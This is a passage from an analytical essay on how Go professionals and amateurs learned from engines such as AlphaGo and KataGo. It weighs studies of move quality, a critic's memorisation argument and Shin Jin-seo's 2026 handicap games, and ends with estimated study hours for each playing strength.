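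Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing strong and weak professionals who had studied for the same number of hours. They could also look at games where the opponent left the pattern. If top players had understood the pattern better, they would lose less ground in those games than weaker players who had played the same first moves. Until someone does this, preparation is the simpler explanation, and the figures are evidence only about copying.

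### What seeing the engine's variations added

Professionals could watch AlphaGo's moves for more than a year before they had a strong engine of their own. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used this delay to ask what helps people learn. (The lead author, Minkyu Shin, is a researcher and not the player.) For 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals, they had an engine choose its own move in the same position and calculated:

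gap = engine's winning chance after its own move − winning chance after the player's move

The gap averaged 3.5 percentage points. It barely shrank between March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee, and October 2017, when the free engine Leela Zero came out. It then fell clearly, but only in the first 50 moves of the game. Moves 51–140 showed no visible improvement by March 2020, when the data end. Players doing military service, and so unable to study with engines, did not improve.

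Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an engine's reasoning, not just its moves. Leela Zero showed its users winning chances and how it would answer moves that nobody had played, while AlphaGo's public games showed only the moves it had played.

The comparison supports the idea that variations help explain a move, but the new engines also gave players far more examples to study. Players had only a limited number of AlphaGo's games, whereas a professional with Leela Zero could analyse any position from any game. More examples might have helped even if the engine had shown only its preferred move.

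The dates are also uncertain. Choi and colleagues count Leela, released in February 2017, as the first public engine. If they are right, some professionals already had an engine for the last eight months of the period in which Shin and colleagues found almost no progress. In that case, either few of them used it or eight months of study was too short to produce measurable progress.

Fan Hui, who lost to AlphaGo before Lee did, seems to have learned faster. According to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, he said the games made him see Go "completely differently", and his world ranking rose sharply. The ranking could have risen for other reasons, but playing AlphaGo did let him try his own ideas on it.

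### How much better the opening moves became

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) extended the measurement to 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, using KataGo to evaluate them. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, because the earlier study had found that players learned mainly in that part of the game. Each move scored 100 minus the winning chance it gave up, in percentage points, so a player who always chose KataGo's move would score 100.

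The scores changed little for 66 years, then rose after 2016–2017 by about 0.6 points for ordinary moves and about 1.1 for novel ones. A novel move is the first move in a game that makes the whole sequence new to the database. Novel moves scored about 0.6 points below other moves before engines, but only 0.1 below afterwards.

A gain of 0.6 on a scale of 100 looks tiny, and *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, by a competitive Go player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale, argues that engines have done little for human play. Its strongest point is about which moves improved, but it also gives figures that help in judging the size of the gain. On an empty board, the author's engine gives White a 60% chance of winning with 7.5 points of compensation and 44% with 6.5, so one point is worth about 16 percentage points early in a game between engines.

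Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If a modern professional gives up 0.6 percentage points less on each of them, the total saving is:

30 × 0.6 = 18 percentage points, or about 18 / 16 = 1.1 points on the board

A modern professional would thus come out of the opening about one point better off than a similar player from before 2016. That advantage would win fewer games between people than between engines, because people make larger mistakes later in the game. But Morse says that at Shin Jin-seo's level, a one-point mistake is almost severe.

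Choi, Kim and colleagues reported a similar figure in 2021, with the average loss per move falling by 0.756 percentage points from 2.47, or nearly a third. They examined 750,990 moves from 25,033 games, exactly 30 per game, so they too left out most of each game.

### Whether players can handle the replies

Players could gain a point in the opening just by memorising it. Shin and colleagues tried to rule this out. The improvement remained when they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total. It also appeared in moves that came straight after the opponent had departed from KataGo's choice. They found improvement in moves 21–50 too, where players could rarely have memorised the best move because 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the database by move 21.

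The critic answers that Go players memorise what to do in one corner or along one side, rather than whole boards, and that early in the game these areas hardly affect each other. The author gives a practice game that matched no game in a large database from move 7 onward. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

The same argument weakens the test that uses departures from KataGo's choice. The author says that early in the game, more than ten moves are often about equally good, and experts know which ones the engine rates highly. An opponent who plays KataGo's second or third choice may still be following a line that both players have studied.

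This criticism is convincing. Improvement after move 20 shows that players can combine local patterns on a new board, but not that they can answer a reply that none of the patterns covers. The criticism also fits the finding that players did not improve in moves 51–140, where the parts of the board affect each other more. The author says that a player makes only five to ten real decisions before move 60 and that the later ones matter more.

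The time it takes to learn the replies depends on the pattern. Morse describes a huge corner joseki in which people still make many errors in competition after years of study. A player can copy its first eight moves immediately and still lose the corner to an opponent who knows the next thirty better. For an easier pattern, someone of dan strength might try ten natural replies against an engine in less than two hours, at ten minutes each.

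The critic also concludes that play in the important part of the game has not progressed. The evidence for that is weaker, because the positions have changed. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly different parts of a board depend on each other. They placed an extra stone at random, recorded how KataGo's forecast of who would own each area changed, and repeated this many times. Groups and areas whose forecasts changed together counted as linked. A board with many strong links scores high for what they call tension.

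In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension rose markedly and peaked in 2016–2019. Among amateurs, stronger players have less tension in their games, so better play alone doesn't explain the rise. If professionals make as many mistakes as before but in more complicated positions, they have probably improved.

However, the rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo, so engines of AlphaGo's type can't have caused all of it. Cerioli and colleagues find that in balanced positions, human error rates still climb steadily through the late middle game, while engines' error rates stay low. Professionals seem to have learned to enter the kinds of positions engines choose without learning to play them nearly as well as engines do.

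Players' accounts of what they have learned may be unreliable. The critic met an old acquaintance who had reached the top rank on a Go server and who explained in detail how studying with AI had got him there. The critic then looked through the man's games and concluded that he had cheated in every one.

### What the best professionals still don't understand

In February 2026, Michelle Kim reported in *MIT Technology Review* that even top players who study with engines, including Shin Jin-seo, don't understand all of the engines' moves. Another leading professional, also called Kim, says that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about developing "a gut feeling". Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that the top players haven't yet worked out general principles behind the moves. Members of a computer-chess forum quoted parts of the article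 in a thread started by Matovic (2026, *Article*).

These professionals had been able to study with public engines for about nine years. They describe learning much as Wu does, and they have no obvious reason to understate what they know. But they may understand most of the moves even if they don't understand all of them, and nobody has counted how many they understand. According to the same article, engines have also narrowed the gap between players by helping everyone perfect their openings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the best players can absorb an engine's moves.

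In Seoul in July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, meaning he placed two stones before KataGo placed its first. Morse values this handicap at about 18 points. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points in 221 moves, according to a Korean newspaper report (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*).

In the first game, KataGo's opening move, the third stone of the game counting Shin Jin-seo's two, approached a corner from an unusual distance. According to 羊城晚报, Shin said afterwards that he had not expected the move, that his preparation was useless within two moves, and that he felt like asking to start again. He had five hours on his clock, so he had plenty of time to think.

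Morse's account suggests that Shin Jin-seo had trouble with the first achievement, deciding whether the move was good. Shin took it as a sign that KataGo would play moves meant to exploit him instead of the best ones. He defended too much, then felt he had to attack, and lost the fight that followed. Morse called the move astoundingly unlikely given KataGo's normal play. It may not have been better than the usual moves. It is also unclear from this one case whether Shin misunderstood the move or lost his composure, and he mostly blamed his state of mind.

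In the second game, KataGo entered a long corner joseki that should have been very hard for a person to play, but he knew the answers because he had studied them with KataGo. In the third, he gave up only about 7 of his 18 points over about 110 moves, or 0.06 points per move. Morse believes that some of this loss was deliberate, to keep the position simple.

Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo was the better reader in all three games but lacked the engine's judgement. Shin could read out three lines that left him ahead by roughly 7, 8 and 9 points, but couldn't reliably tell which was which. This supports Wu's view of where engines are furthest ahead, although it is one teacher's opinion.

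Lee Sedol compares the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo to that between heaven and earth (장, 2026, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*). He takes Go as proof that people improve quickly as they learn from AI. However, he may be modest about his own play, and Shin might have surpassed him without engines. Even players who gain a great deal from engines can be unable to explain many of the engines' moves.

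### Estimates for different playing strengths

Nobody has measured how long a player of a given strength needs to learn when a move like AlphaGo's shoulder hit applies, but a rough estimate is possible if its assumptions are explicit. The modest goal here is for the player to judge about 80% of paired positions correctly for this one kind of move.

Players below dan level first have to get strong enough to judge an engine's answers. Morse says that weaker players treat the engine as an answer sheet, while he can use it to test a theory, such as that a certain order of moves would gain half a point. If KataGo's analysis shows that it loses three points, he tries to work out why. The estimate assumes that a novice needs 2,000 hours to reach dan strength and an average club player 1,000. Morse took up the game after AlphaGo beat Lee and was teaching it ten years later, so a keen player can reach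 that level within a decade.

The player then has to study cases. The chess grandmasters improved after only four examples of each concept, in limited study time, but still got about half of the new positions wrong. Suppose a firmer grasp takes a dan player 200 positions where the shoulder hit is worth considering and a professional 100, at ten minutes each. Both position counts are guesses.

Without commentary, the player must also find the cases. If such a move is a serious candidate in one position out of 50, and checking a position with an engine takes three minutes, finding one case takes 150 minutes. The total is:

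time = hours to reach dan strength + cases × (time to find one + time to study it)

For a dan player, this gives 200 × 160 minutes, or about 530 hours. An expert who had already collected the positions would reduce it to 200 × 10 minutes, or about 33 hours. For a professional, it would take about 270 hours without the expert's help and 17 hours with it.

The time saved depends heavily on how rare the relevant positions are. If one position in ten were relevant, the dan player would need about 130 hours without help instead of 530. Nearly all of the saving comes from the expert's choice of positions, and a program that searched game records could make that choice without explaining anything. Good comments might shorten the ten minutes per position, and false ones would lengthen it, but no experiment in Go has measured either effect.

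A commenter on *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* thinks an engine is a worse partner than a person for reviewing games because it is so strong. But Morse says he used to rely on what stronger players told him, and would probably have had to go to Asia to meet enough of them. A dan player can now get much of that help from KataGo, so commentary probably matters less at that level than it did in 2016.

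A written explanation matters least for top professionals, because no stronger person exists to write it. For a novice, it can't replace years of play. Biddulph's eight hours might be enough to learn the rules and follow an explanation of what move 37 did in that game, but probably not to judge the same move in a different position.

If Wu is right that the judgement is essentially a general feel for positions, dan players may never reach 80%, however long they study. In that case, the hours given for everyone below professional level would be too low. The professionals in the record could discuss moves with colleagues, so "no commentary" means only that nobody provided commentary systematically.

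| Playing strength | Engine, no expert commentary | Engine and expert commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | About 2,500 hours (estimated) | About 2,000 hours (estimated) |
| Average club player | About 1,500 hours (estimated) | About 1,000 hours (estimated) |
| Dan player | About 530 hours, or 130 if cases are common (estimated) | About 33 hours (estimated) |
| Professional | About 270 hours for this kind of move (estimated); no visible gain in moves 51–140 overall by March 2020 (measured) | About 17 hours (estimated) |
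| Top professional | Some engine moves still unclear after about nine years (reported by players); in chess, correct answers rose from 25% to 47% after brief study (measured) | Little or no saving (estimated) |
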